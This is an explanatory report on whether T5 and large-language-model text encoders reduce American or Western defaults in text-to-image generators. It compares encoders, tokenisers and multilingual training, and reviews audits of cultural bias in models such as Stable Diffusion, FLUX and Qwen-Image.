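# Whether T5 and large language model text encoders reduce Western defaults in image generation

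## How could a text encoder affect which country an image looks like?

Most text-to-image generators have two main parts. A text encoder converts the written prompt into vectors (lists of numbers), and an image generator, usually a diffusion model, turns those vectors and random noise into a picture. Early popular systems such as Stable Diffusion took their text encoder from CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on pictures and their mostly English captions. In 2022, Google's Imagen instead used the encoder from T5, a language model trained only on text. Developers have since added T5 to CLIP, dropped CLIP, or moved to large language models (LLMs) like those behind chatbots.

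The Western default is the tendency of image generators to produce pictures that look Western, and above all American, when the prompt names no place. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025), an audit of five open models by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and other institutions, shows this tendency in pictures of brides and grooms, chefs and farmers. In its printed samples from two of the models, prompts that name no country produce almost the same pictures as prompts that name the United States.

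An encoder trained on far more text, perhaps in many languages, might reduce Western defaults such as showing a bride in a white dress, but that depends on which part of the system causes them.

### One prompt, from words to picture

A tokeniser first cuts a prompt such as "a bride and groom" into pieces from a fixed list and replaces each piece with a number. CLIP's list has 49,152 pieces, and Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) capped the input at 76 pieces in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. Common English words usually stay whole, while rarer or foreign ones tend to break into fragments.

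The text encoder then gives each piece a vector and adjusts it based on the other words. For example, "groom" gets a vector suited to a man at a wedding when it follows "bride", but not when it follows "horse". The encoder outputs a sequence of these vectors, which contains no pixels.

The image generator starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps. The prompt enters through a mechanism called cross-attention, which *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) defines as

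Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Here each region of the half-finished image supplies a query (Q), and each text vector supplies a key (K) and a value (V); d is the length of the query and key vectors. A region whose query matches the key for "groom" takes in more of the value for "groom", and that part of the image becomes a man in wedding clothes. Stable Diffusion 3, described in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), instead puts text and image vectors into one sequence, where each kind can attend to the other. In both designs, most of this processing happens on a compressed version of the image, which a separate network, the autoencoder, then expands into pixels.

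Only some of these parts change while the system trains on captioned pictures. Training adds noise to a picture, gives the generator the noisy version along with the vectors for its caption, and adjusts the generator to predict the noise. The text encoder's weights normally stay frozen. This is mainly to save computation, as *A Survey of Diffusion Based Image Generation Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) explains, and it lets developers compute all the caption vectors once, in advance. The 2021 latent diffusion model was an exception, because its developers trained the text encoder and the generator together. The autoencoder is trained on images earlier and also stays fixed.

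The matrices that turn text vectors into keys and values are trained with the image generator. In *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) compared text encoders by training a new generator for each one on the same 46 million captioned images. In this setup, the frozen encoder supplies the vector for "bride", and the generator learns from the images what to paint for that vector.

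### What each kind of encoder learns

Radford and colleagues trained CLIP's image encoder and text encoder together to match images with their captions. They collected 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet using 500,000 search queries, starting from every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. In each batch of 32,768 pairs, training moved the vectors for matching images and captions closer together and the vectors for mismatched ones apart. CLIP's text vectors therefore encode associations between words and how things look. If most captions with "bride" came with pictures of white gowns, the vector for "bride" will lie near the vectors for those pictures, so the text encoder itself can have a visual default. CLIP learns little about a garment that appears in few captioned photographs, even if people have written a lot about it.

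T5 learns by filling gaps in text. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) describes a baseline objective that removes 15% of the tokens in a passage, puts a marker in place of each missing run, and trains the model to restore the words. The training text was about 750 gigabytes of web pages that a language detector rated at least 99% likely to be English. Given "the bride wore a red ___ at the ceremony in Jaipur", the model can learn that "lehenga" fits and "tuxedo" does not. It can also learn that Jaipur is in India and which garments go with which ceremonies, provided somebody wrote it down in English. It has never processed an image, so it can learn what a lehenga looks like only from written descriptions.

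An LLM encoder starts from a model trained to predict the next token from the ones before it. This model has no separate encoder to extract, so developers run the prompt through it and use its internal vectors. The choice of layer matters a good deal. Wang and colleagues scored how well images matched long, complicated prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1. The LLM Mistral-7B scored 0.675 with vectors from its last layer and 0.769 with a normalised average over all layers, while T5-XXL, the largest T5, scored 0.741 with its last layer. The test did not measure culture. Like T5, an LLM can contribute only what it learned about a culture from text, though often from more text and more languages. Some newer encoders also take images as input, so they could in principle combine written facts with knowledge of how things look. *Survey of Video Diffusion Models* (2025) lists HunyuanVideo and SkyReels-V1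 among the video generators that use such encoders.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

An image model can be culturally biased in at least three ways, and changing its text encoder could plausibly reduce one kind of bias without affecting the others.

A model's default is what it draws for a country-agnostic prompt, one with no country, region or culture in it, such as "a bride and groom". *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (2022) treats the general problem that a text can leave open details that a photograph mostly has to show. Here, the image has to show the couple wearing something and standing somewhere, though the prompt specifies neither. Because no single image is the correct one, the default has to be measured over many images, by how much they vary and how many of them look American.

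Another is cultural fidelity, or how accurately the model draws a culture that the prompt names. For example, a Nigerian viewer can judge whether an image of "a bride and groom in Nigeria" is right. The model may fail by ignoring the country, or by drawing something recognisably African that wouldn't be found at a Nigerian wedding.

Finally, the encoder can affect how the image changes with the language of the prompt. A user may type the Hindi for "a bride and groom". If the encoder fails to represent the words, the picture will have little to do with a wedding. If it succeeds, the couple may look American, as they would in English, or they may look Indian because the prompt was in Hindi. Following the language or script of a prompt, rather than the culture its words name, is a surface tendency. It can look like cultural sensitivity, but it can also produce an Indian wedding when a user asks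 in Hindi for a wedding in Mexico.

### The default as a mixture

Some notation helps to locate the encoder's influence. Let k range over places. Then

P(image | prompt) = Σₖ P(k | prompt) × P(image | k, prompt)

The pictures a model draws for a prompt are a mix of American-looking ones, Indian-looking ones and so on. P(k | prompt) is the share that looks like country k, and P(image | k, prompt) describes what those pictures look like. The Western default concerns the shares when the prompt doesn't name a country. Naming a country should push its share close to 1, and cultural fidelity then depends mostly on P(image | k, prompt).

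Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 training pictures have the caption "wedding", and that 800 look American, 100 Indian, 50 Nigerian and 50 like somewhere else. If the encoder conveys the word "wedding" perfectly and the generator reproduces the proportions in its training data, about 80% of the weddings it draws will look American. A more capable encoder would not change that share, because the first one already conveys everything in the caption.

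The encoder can make a large difference when the prompt is "a wedding in Nigeria". If a weak encoder loses the country half the time, half the images come out as if the prompt were just "wedding", and only 5% of those look Nigerian. The Nigerian share is then 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 5% = 52.5%. An encoder that always conveys the country raises it to 100%. The clothes may still be wrong, because the generator was trained on few images of Nigerian weddings.

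The 80% figure is too low, because people tend to mention what they find unusual when they write captions. Suppose the captions name the country for 20 of the 800 American pictures and 130 of the 200 others. That leaves 780 American pictures and 70 others whose captions name no place. A prompt that names no place most resembles those captions, so the expected American share rises to 780/850, or about 92%.

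*The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) measured something similar for gender by comparing Stable Diffusion's output with its training data for 62 occupations. Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training images but only 10% of those the model generated. However, the figure was also 10% among training images whose captions didn't mention gender. Across all the occupations, the model's apparent amplification of gender imbalance fell from 12.57 percentage points to 4.35 when the comparison included only training images whose captions had no gender words and were worded similarly to the prompts. So the captions account for most of the gap, but not all of it.

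Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues (2024) give a similar explanation for more ordinary attributes in *GRADE*. They found that models often produce one version of an object (98% of cookies were round, for example), and they trace this partly to training captions that never mention the attribute.

Real systems also reproduce the proportions in the training data less faithfully than the formula implies. Most use guidance, which at each step exaggerates the difference between the generator's prediction with the prompt and its prediction without it. This makes images follow the prompt more closely, but usually reduces their variety. Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) also warn in the Imagen paper, *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, that generative models may drop rare kinds of image altogether. An 80% majority in the training data could well become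 95% of the generated images.

### Two hypotheses, and what each predicts

This suggests two competing explanations. The encoder hypothesis is that images look Western in large part because CLIP represents non-Western terms and languages badly, so a better encoder should help. The image hypothesis is that an encoder can't help when the prompt names no place, because the generator fills in the location based on its training images.

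The best argument for the image hypothesis comes from the training objective. A generator trained to predict noise with the least squared error ideally learns the average prediction over all training pictures that fit the noisy image and the caption's vectors. If two encoders each give "a bride and groom" vectors that no other prompt shares, the ideal prediction is the same for both, even if one encoder's vectors contain many facts about Korean weddings.

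But generators are not ideal, and most prompts appear rarely or never in their training captions. For a rare prompt, the generator must extrapolate from captions with similar vectors, and the encoder determines which captions those are. The encoder hypothesis is strongest for these prompts. Suppose "lehenga" hardly occurs in the captions but "Indian bridal skirt" occurs more often. If the encoder places the two close together, the generator can draw a lehenga using what it learned from images captioned "Indian bridal skirt". The same mechanism might shift the default a little for unusual country-agnostic prompts. It should have much less effect on "a bride and groom", which is probably a very common caption.

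| | Encoder hypothesis | Image hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Default under country-agnostic prompts | Becomes less American as encoders improve | Stays put when only the encoder changes; moves with the images, the captions or the wording of the prompt |
| Cultural fidelity when a culture is named | Improves, most of all for rare terms | Improves where the old encoder lost the term, then stalls where pictures are few |
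| Response to prompt language | Prompts in other languages work about as well as English ones, and may bring in local settings | Prompts in other languages become intelligible but inherit the English default |

A perfect multilingual encoder would give the Hindi for "a bride and groom" nearly the same vectors as the English. Under the image hypothesis, the Hindi prompt would then produce the same American-looking couple, so better language coverage would spread the default further. Hindi prompts would produce Indian weddings without mentioning India only if the vectors retained some trace of the language and the generator had learned to connect that trace with Indian pictures.

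Imagen used T5, a text-only encoder, and was trained on pictures with English captions. Saharia and colleagues found that it still tended to generate people with lighter skin and to follow Western gender stereotypes when depicting professions. They called their assessment preliminary and did not compare Imagen with a version that used CLIP, so it shows that T5 did not remove these biases, but not whether T5 reduced them.

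Comparing old models with new ones doesn't isolate the encoder's effect either, because released models also differ in size, training pictures and captions. Rassin and colleagues scored the variety of images on a scale from 0 to 1. Stable Diffusion 1.4, which uses CLIP, got 0.64, while Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev, which both use T5-XXL, got 0.47. But the three sizes of DeepFloyd IF, an open model based on Imagen that also uses T5, scored between 0.61 and 0.64. Stable Diffusion 3 was trained on an even mix of original captions and longer machine-written ones, which could by itself change which pictures go with captions that name no place. A better test would follow Wang and colleagues in changing only the encoder, using prompts about brides, chefs and farmers that name no country.

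## Which encoders replaced CLIP, and which languages did they learn?

Developers most often supplemented or replaced CLIP with T5-XXL, which Google pretrained on English text alone. T5-XXL therefore did not bring multilingual pretraining to Imagen, Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX.1. A handful of mostly Chinese systems, and most recent systems that use an LLM, have newer encoders that were pretrained on multiple languages.

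### T5-XXL and its English corpus

*GenTron* (2024) reports that, among earlier image models, Imagen, DeepFloyd IF, DALL-E 3 and the open model PixArt-α use T5-XXL alone, while eDiff-I and Emu combine it with CLIP. In *oboro* (2025), Mizutani, Matano and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 use two CLIP encoders plus T5-XXL, and that FLUX.1 uses CLIP plus T5. They explain that CLIP supplies objects and styles while T5 supplies grammar, spatial relations and spelling, but they don't discuss languages other than English.

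T5 was trained on C4, a cleaned-up copy of the pages that Common Crawl, a public web archive, collected in April 2019. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* says the cleaning kept only English pages because most of the tasks the team wanted to test were in English. C4 also keeps a line only if it ends in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark. That rule alone would have removed most Hindi and Chinese lines, because Hindi sentences usually end in a vertical stroke (।) and Chinese ones in a small circle (。).

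Xue, Constant and colleagues (2020) built *mT5*, the multilingual version of T5. Because some languages are scarce online, they used all 71 monthly scrapes Common Crawl had released, and they replaced T5's punctuation rule with a minimum line length. They kept every language with at least 10,000 pages, which gave 101 languages, counting a language written in two scripts only once.

English would still have swamped the rest, so they sampled each language L with probability

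p(L) ∝ |L|^α, with α = 0.3

where |L| is the number of examples in that language. Suppose English had 1,000 times as many examples as Hindi. The model would then train on about 1,000^0.3 ≈ 8 English passages for each Hindi one, instead of 1,000.

mT5 learned more languages than T5 and does almost as well in English. On SQuAD, an English question-answering test scored out of 100, the largest mT5 got 95.6 and the largest T5 got 96.2. mT5 came out in 2020, two years before Imagen, so the builders of Imagen and its successors could have used it. They probably had little reason to, because their captions were mostly English. *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering* (2022) estimates that 95% of the captions in LAION-400M, a widely used image collection, are in English, with less than 0.1% each in Arabic and Hindi.

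Even developers outside the English-speaking world have picked T5. Mizutani and colleagues built oboro, an image model for Japan's animation industry, from scratch with Japanese government support. They chose T5-XXL as the text encoder because it did well in their experiments.

T5-XXL, the text encoder in DeepFloyd IF, learned by restoring missing words in English passages. *Navigating Cultural Chasms* (Ventura, Ben-David and colleagues, 2023) mistakenly groups it with XLM-R, a language model trained on 100 languages, as an encoder whose training explicitly brings similar words in different languages closer together. The paper's own check of DeepFloyd IF's vocabulary also suggests this grouping is wrong, since it found letters for English, Spanish, German, French and Russian, but none for Greek, Arabic, Hebrew, Chinese or Hindi. The mistake affects the paper's conclusions, which attribute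 the weak cultural differences in DeepFloyd IF's images to multilingual training that T5-XXL never had.

### What happens to a Chinese or Hindi prompt

T5's tokeniser has a fixed list of 32,000 word pieces, built from English, German, French and Romanian text. German, French and Romanian were included because the team also tested T5 on translation into those languages. The tokeniser replaces each unbroken run of characters not on the list with a single "unknown" marker.

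The Chinese for "bride and groom", 新郎和新娘, has no spaces, so T5's encoder receives it as a space, one unknown marker and an end marker. The Hindi version, दूल्हा और दुल्हन, has three words and becomes three unknown markers separated by spaces. लाल किला दिल्ली, which means "Red Fort Delhi", becomes the same sequence.

The encoder therefore gives the wedding and fort prompts identical vectors, so a generator that depends on T5 alone can't distinguish them. Training that generator on millions of Hindi captions wouldn't help, because the difference between the prompts is lost before it reaches the generator. The same Hindi in Latin letters, "dulha aur dulhan", would at least reach T5 as word fragments, though T5 has learned little about what they mean.

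CLIP's tokeniser works on bytes, the units computers use to store text, so it can process any text without an unknown marker. Each Chinese character and each Hindi letter or sign takes three bytes, so the Chinese prompt takes 15 bytes and the Hindi prompt, with 14 letters and signs, takes 42. These are upper limits on the number of pieces, because the tokeniser joins bytes into longer pieces where its list allows. The released CLIP encoder accepts up to 77 pieces, including a start and an end marker, which leaves 75 for the prompt. In the worst case, 25 Hindi letters and signs would use all 75.

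| Prompt | What T5's encoder receives | What CLIP's encoder receives |
|---|---|---|
| 新郎和新娘 (bride and groom) | One unknown marker | Up to 15 pieces that identify the characters |
| दूल्हा और दुल्हन (bride and groom) | Three unknown markers | Up to 42 pieces that identify the characters |
| लाल किला दिल्ली (Red Fort Delhi) | Three unknown markers, as for the wedding | A different set of pieces |

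CLIP can therefore tell the two Hindi prompts apart, but it could only have learned what they mean if its training captions included enough Hindi. In Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, a Chinese or Hindi prompt can influence the picture only through CLIP, the older and smaller encoder. Dropping CLIP and keeping T5 would make these systems worse at such prompts.

*Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering* tested image models on two English prompts translated into 11 languages with Google Translate. With Greek, Hindi, Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, the T5 model "appears to ignore the caption completely". T5's vocabulary lacks the scripts of these six languages, which may explain the failures, although two prompts are a small sample.

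mT5 has no such gap. Its list has 250,000 pieces, and it falls back on bytes for anything else, so that it can represent any string. But a tokeniser that preserves the characters is only the first requirement. The encoder also has to have learned the language, and the generator has to connect the resulting vectors with pictures. *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering* raises the last point about ByT5, a relative of T5 that works on bytes and covers more than 100 languages. If the encoder gives a sentence and its translation similar vectors, a generator trained on English captions should need only a handful of examples in each other language. If the vectors for different languages lie far apart, it will need many more.

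### Encoders trained to imitate CLIP

One way to get such matching vectors is to train a multilingual encoder to copy English CLIP. M-CLIP and AltCLIP both do this, starting from XLM-R. AltDiffusion uses AltCLIP, and the Russian model Kandinsky 2.1 uses M-CLIP. In its simplest form, the training takes an English caption x and its translation x′, and minimises

‖S(x′) − T(x)‖²

where T(x) is English CLIP's vector for the caption and S(x′) is the new encoder's vector for the translation. This requires no pictures. A generator that works with CLIP's vectors can then accept other languages with little or no further training.

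The new encoder may also inherit CLIP's defaults. If CLIP's vector for "bride" lies near pictures of white gowns, training moves the vector for the Hindi word दुल्हन towards them too, even though most Hindi writing about brides describes something else. XLM-R may have learned those descriptions from Hindi web pages, but the training objective rewards it only for matching CLIP. If a word with no close English equivalent, such as "lehenga", is translated as "skirt", the encoder learns to give it the vector for "skirt".

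AltCLIP has a second training stage that uses captioned images in several languages, which could weaken the inherited default by moving दुल्हन ("bride") away from the white gown. Ventura and colleagues found that the nationality suggested by AltDiffusion's images didn't match the language of the prompt for only two of the ten languages, and in those cases the images looked American or German. That would fit an inherited default, but the image generator could equally be responsible.

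Later projects apply the same idea to whole image models. *PEA-Diffusion* (2023) uses a small adapter to connect other encoders, including a Chinese CLIP and the language model ChatGLM-6B, to image generators. The adapter learns from a teacher model based on SDXL, the 2023 version of Stable Diffusion, so the generator responds to Chinese prompts using what a mostly English system learned about pictures. *CTA-Flux* (2025) adds a trained branch for Chinese text to FLUX and leaves the English and image branches frozen. It reports better pictures of Chinese subjects, so changing only the text side can bring out some of that content, although the new branch also learned from Chinese captions and their pictures.

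### Encoders trained for Chinese and English

Chinese developers have also trained new bilingual encoders on captioned pictures. *Taiyi-Diffusion-XL* (2024) describes a Chinese-English CLIP and an image model built on it. The image model beat earlier Chinese-language models on COCO-CN, which pairs Chinese captions with photographs from COCO, a standard English-captioned collection. A high score shows that the model can follow Chinese prompts, but the benchmark doesn't test how well it depicts China.

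Hunyuan-DiT, from the Chinese company Tencent, comes closest to a multilingual counterpart of Stable Diffusion 3. In *Hunyuan-DiT*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) combined a multilingual T5 with a bilingual CLIP that they trained on billions of image-caption pairs. They trained the image generator on the better pictures from that set. Prompts can be up to 256 tokens long, and the text vectors enter the generator through cross-attention.

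They also tested the encoders separately, in a smaller version of the model with 0.7 billion parameters. The bilingual CLIP alone did better than the multilingual T5 alone, and the two together did best. Placing the two encoders' sequences of vectors one after the other worked better than merging them into longer vectors, perhaps because the generator could then attend to each encoder's output separately.

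The CLIP in this test beat the T5, even though it had learned only two languages and the T5 had learned 101. Unlike the T5, the CLIP had been trained on images. Saharia and colleagues found the reverse with English encoders, where raters preferred T5-XXL to CLIP on difficult prompts. But Li and colleagues used prompts from COCO and automatic measures of image quality and text-image match. The ranking might be different for prompts about Chinese festivals, and it doesn't show which encoder would do better in a language such as Hindi, which the CLIP was not built for.

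### Large language models as encoders

Kolors, from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, uses the General Language Model (GLM) as its text encoder instead of CLIP. According to the technical report's abstract, which appears in Hugging Face's *Kolors* documentation, the developers chose GLM over T5, which Imagen and Stable Diffusion 3 use, because GLM handles both English and Chinese better. The released model uses ChatGLM3-6B, with frozen weights and a limit of 256 tokens. The only CLIP component in the documentation is an optional image encoder for reference pictures.

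ByteDance's Seedream 2.0 combines a language model with ByT5, which it uses only for words that should appear as writing in the image, such as the Chinese characters on a shop sign. According to *Seedream 2.0* (2025), both encoders process these words, and a small network then converts ByT5's vectors to match those of the language model. ByT5 therefore helps the system spell, but there is no reason to expect it to change which people the system depicts.

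Three open models from 2025 use different LLM encoders. HiDream-I1 keeps two CLIP encoders and T5-XXL and adds Meta's Llama 3.1. Meta lists eight supported languages for Llama 3.1, including Hindi but not Chinese. Qwen-Image uses Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, which accepts images as well as text and is strong in Chinese and English. FLUX.2 replaced FLUX.1's CLIP and T5 encoders with a model from the French company Mistral that also accepts images and covers dozens of languages.

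Not all language models used as encoders are very multilingual, though. Lumina-Image 2.0 uses Gemma-2-2B, which Google trained mainly on English. Kandinsky 3 uses Flan-UL2, a large relative of T5 whose base model Google also trained on the English corpus C4, but *SoS* (Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher, 2026) lists Kandinsky 3 among the models that explicitly support several languages. A developer's claim that a model accepts other languages doesn't mean its encoder learned much from them.

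### The systems by encoder

The table sorts the systems by the encoder that replaced or joined CLIP. The last column refers to the text that encoder was trained on, not the captions used to train the image generator.

| System | Text encoder | Original CLIP kept? | Languages of the new encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| **English T5 or a close relative** | | | |
| Imagen, DeepFloyd IF, PixArt-α | T5-XXL | No | English |
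| Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 | Two CLIP encoders, T5-XXL | Yes | English |
| FLUX.1 | CLIP, T5-XXL | Yes | English |
| Kandinsky 3 | Flan-UL2 | No | Mainly English |
| **Bilingual or multilingual encoder** | | | |
| AltDiffusion | AltCLIP, built on XLM-R | No, but its replacement imitates it | 100 in XLM-R, fewer in the later training |
| Hunyuan-DiT | Bilingual CLIP, multilingual T5 | No, Tencent trained its own | Chinese and English (CLIP); 101 languages (T5) |
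| **LLM encoder** | | | |
| Kolors | ChatGLM3-6B | No | Chinese and English |
| Seedream 2.0 | LLM, with ByT5 for writing in the image | No | Chinese and English (LLM); over 100 languages (ByT5) |
| Lumina-Image 2.0 | Gemma-2-2B | No | Mainly English |
| HiDream-I1 | Two CLIP encoders, T5-XXL, Llama 3.1 | Yes | English (T5); eight supported languages (Llama) |
| Qwen-Image | Qwen2.5-VL | No | Many, strongest in Chinese and English |
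| FLUX.2 | Mistral model with image input | No | Dozens |

If FLUX.1 showed weaker Western defaults than Stable Diffusion 1.5, multilingual pretraining couldn't be the reason, because the encoder it added was trained only on English. Hunyuan-DiT and Kolors are better tests of whether language has an effect. But their developers also collected their own images, so a more Chinese-looking default in either model could come from those images.

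## When the prompt names no country, do newer models still draw the United States?

Newer models with T5 or LLM encoders still draw something close to the United States when a prompt names no country. It is harder to tell whether they do so less than CLIP-only models, because hardly anyone has tested both generations the same way.

### The default under CLIP

In *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models*, Basu, Babu and Pruthi (2023) asked 540 people in 27 countries to rate pictures from DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion. Both models used CLIP to represent the prompt. The prompts had the form "high definition image of a house", with ten nouns common in captions, such as kitchen, road, wedding and flag. Participants scored how well each picture reflected the houses or kitchens around them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (to a great extent).

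American participants gave an average of 3.35 and Indian participants 3.23. Canada came third with 2.82, and the lowest averages came from Greece (1.94) and Japan (1.95). India came first for DALL-E 2, with 3.44 against 3.24 for the United States, while the United States came first for Stable Diffusion, with 3.46 against 3.03 for India.

"American" describes these results better than "Western". South Africa (2.74) and Brazil (2.69) scored slightly above the United Kingdom (2.65) and well above Germany (2.26). Basu and colleagues found no significant difference between rich Western countries and the rest, and no correlation with income per head (−0.03), but a fairly strong one with population (0.64). English may matter too, since people use it widely in five of the six top-scoring countries, although Australia and New Zealand scored below average. The sample limits all of these findings, because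 most of the 27 countries are European, South Africa is the only African one, and China is missing.

Ratings from different countries are also hard to compare, because some people rate more generously than others, and a country with many kinds of house will match more pictures. A better check is to add the country's name to the prompt and see how much the same country's ratings change. Naming the country raised the average rating across all 27 countries by 1.10 points. The United States had the smallest gain, only 0.19 points, and just 0.05 for Stable Diffusion alone, so prompts that named no country were already giving Americans roughly what they would have got by naming the United States.

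*Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) links this default to the training data, noting that Stable Diffusion 1.3 was trained only on LAION2B-en, a set of images with English captions.

The switch to T5 in Imagen did not remove such biases. Saharia and colleagues reported lighter skin and Western gender stereotypes in its pictures of people, and social and cultural biases in its pictures of activities, events and objects. They also expected some bias from T5 because it was trained on web text. They gave no figures, and outside researchers could not run a study like Basu's on Imagen because Google did not release the model.

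### Five newer models

*Exposing Blindspots* tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX.1 schnell, HiDream-I1, Qwen-Image and NextStep-1, which process prompts in different ways. NextStep-1 has no separate text encoder. A single network, built from the language model Qwen2.5-14B, processes the prompt and generates the image piece by piece.

The prompts covered 36 subjects, from houses and snacks to farmers and religious rituals. Each subject came in a traditional, a modern and an unspecified version, as in "Traditional house in Kenya, photorealistic". The researchers used six countries (China, India, Kenya, Korea, Nigeria and the United States) and also ran prompts without a country. They then measured how alike the pictures for any two countries were, separately for each model:

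1. CLIP's image encoder turned each picture into a vector.
2. Principal component analysis reduced each vector to two numbers, keeping the two directions in which the pictures differed most.
3. A clustering algorithm, k-means, sorted the pictures into groups. Each country then had a list of proportions, giving the share of its pictures in each group.
4. A formula compared the lists for each pair of countries.

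The formula combines two measures of similarity. One is C, the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if they have the same proportions. The other comes from the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 for identical lists and grows as they diverge. For lists p and q with average m = ½(p + q),

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where KL(p‖m) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ / mₖ)

The final score is the harmonic mean of the two similarities:

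h = 2C(1 − JSD) / (C + 1 − JSD)

In an invented example, a model's American pictures split 60%, 30% and 10% across three groups, and its pictures for prompts that name no country split 50%, 30% and 20%. Then h is about 0.98. If the model's Nigerian pictures split 10%, 30% and 60%, their score against the American ones is below 0.6.

The United States and no named country were the most similar pair, with an average similarity of 0.892 across the five models (95% confidence interval 0.844 to 0.931). China and Korea came next at 0.888, followed by Kenya and Nigeria at 0.864. The variance between models was close to zero for all three pairs.

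The researchers also measured how traditional or modern each model's pictures look. They took the similarity of each picture's CLIP vector to a "traditional" reference vector and subtracted its similarity to a "modern" one, so a negative score means the picture looks modern. The table lists each model's encoder and average score.

| Model | Text encoder | No country named | United States | Range of the other five countries |
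|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Two CLIP encoders, T5-XXL | −0.07 | −0.06 | −0.03 to 0.03 |
| FLUX.1 schnell | CLIP, T5-XXL | −0.04 | −0.05 | −0.02 to 0.04 |
| HiDream-I1 | Two CLIP encoders, T5-XXL, Llama 3.1 | −0.08 | −0.10 | −0.02 to 0.02 |
| Qwen-Image | Qwen2.5-VL | −0.06 | −0.05 | −0.02 to 0.01 |
| NextStep-1 | None separate, built from Qwen2.5-14B | −0.06 | −0.07 | 0.00 to 0.03 |

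In every model, pictures from prompts that named no country leaned modern about as much as American ones, and none of the other five countries showed a significant modern lean. This is a second way in which the default resembles the United States and not the other countries, although looking modern isn't the same as looking American.

The two models without a CLIP text encoder behaved like the three that have one. Qwen-Image, NextStep-1 and HiDream-I1 come from Chinese companies, which probably had more Chinese pictures to train on than the makers of Stable Diffusion did. Neither dropping CLIP nor coming from a Chinese company moved the default noticeably away from the United States, at least for English prompts, but a comparison of five models could easily miss a small effect.

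The bias toward light skin seen in Imagen also appeared again. The researchers used each model to generate ten pictures for each of 12 occupations, with prompts that mentioned neither gender nor ethnicity. Light skin predominated in most occupations.

### Has the default become weaker?

*Exposing Blindspots* can't show whether newer text encoders have weakened the default, because all five models it tests are recent and none relies on CLIP alone. The score of 0.892 would be an improvement only if an older CLIP-only model, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, scored higher on the same measure.

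The default pictures scored 0.892 for similarity to the models' pictures of the United States. China and Korea scored almost the same with each other, and the confidence intervals for the two pairs nearly coincided, so the score does not mean that the default pictures are 89% American. India was often close to both the United States and the default, which the researchers interpret as partial assimilation, meaning that the models make India look American. But the measure is symmetrical, so it would give the same result if the default pictures contained much that looks Indian. India also had high ratings in Basu and colleagues' survey.

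*Hidden Bias in the Machine* (Porikli and Porikli, 2025) compares an older model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, which uses only CLIP, with a newer one, FLUX.1, which adds T5-XXL. People labeled over 16,000 pictures that the two models generated from prompts naming no country. For flattering descriptions of places, such as "a beautiful town", 99% of the pictures from both models looked Western, compared with about 62% in a Google image search with the same prompts.

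FLUX.1 usually drew a larger share of white people than Stable Diffusion did. The share rose from 70% to 96% for well-paid occupations such as doctor and engineer, from 43% to 88% for badly paid ones such as janitor, and from 29% to 95% for unflattering descriptions of families. It stayed about the same for positive activities such as studying, at 76% and 75%.

These results do not suggest that adding T5 weakened the default, but they are only weak evidence that it grew stronger. Many of the FLUX.1 percentages are multiples of 5 or 10, which suggests that some categories contained only 10 or 20 labelled pictures. Race is also a poor guide to country, since a white janitor could be in Ohio or Argentina. And the two models differ in many ways besides the encoder.

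### The trouble with using CLIP as the judge

The similarity scores in *Exposing Blindspots* depend on CLIP's image encoder, which was trained mostly on English captions. If CLIP represents Chinese and Korean clothing poorly, pictures for the two countries will get similar vectors even when a Korean viewer could easily tell them apart. The score of 0.888 may therefore partly reflect CLIP's limitations. The same could be true of the American default if CLIP's vectors don't capture small signs that a kitchen is not American. Reducing each vector to two numbers discards more detail. Because the images cover 36 subjects, the main differences that remain are probably between subjects, such as food and buildings, rather than between countries.

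Basu and colleagues had already tried to replace their human raters with CLIP. They compared CLIP's vector for a prompt naming a country with its vector for the picture, but concluded that the results did not match people's ratings well enough.

Another experiment in *Exposing Blindspots* shows how much CLIP's scores can differ from people's ratings. The researchers had editing models alter a picture five times in a row, each time telling them to make it represent a given subject in a given country. They tracked CLIPScore, a standard measure of how well a picture matches a text, based on the similarity of their CLIP vectors. They also asked 17 people to rate image quality and cultural representation, each only for their own country.

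After five edits, CLIPScore rose by less than 1% on average, while human ratings fell in nearly every case. For Qwen-Image's editing model and pictures of Nigeria, CLIPScore rose by 5.1% and the human rating fell by 66.1%. The correlation between the two measures was only 0.42.

Part of that decline came from the ordinary damage that repeated editing does to a picture, since the human score averaged ratings of quality and culture. Ratings of American pictures fell by about 54%, almost as much as those of Nigerian ones. An automatic measure of visual appeal also tracked the human ratings much better than CLIPScore did, with a correlation of 0.78. Still, the experiment shows that CLIPScore can stay level while ratings from people who know the country fall sharply.

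This doesn't refute the 0.892 result. CLIPScore compares pictures with text, whereas the country comparison uses only pictures, and CLIP may well be better at that. The near-identical printed samples of brides, chefs and farmers also support the result. But the 17 raters never judged the default pictures. Showing those pictures to people from all six countries, as Basu and colleagues did with older models, would test this result better than another automatic score.

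### Which values do the default pictures show?

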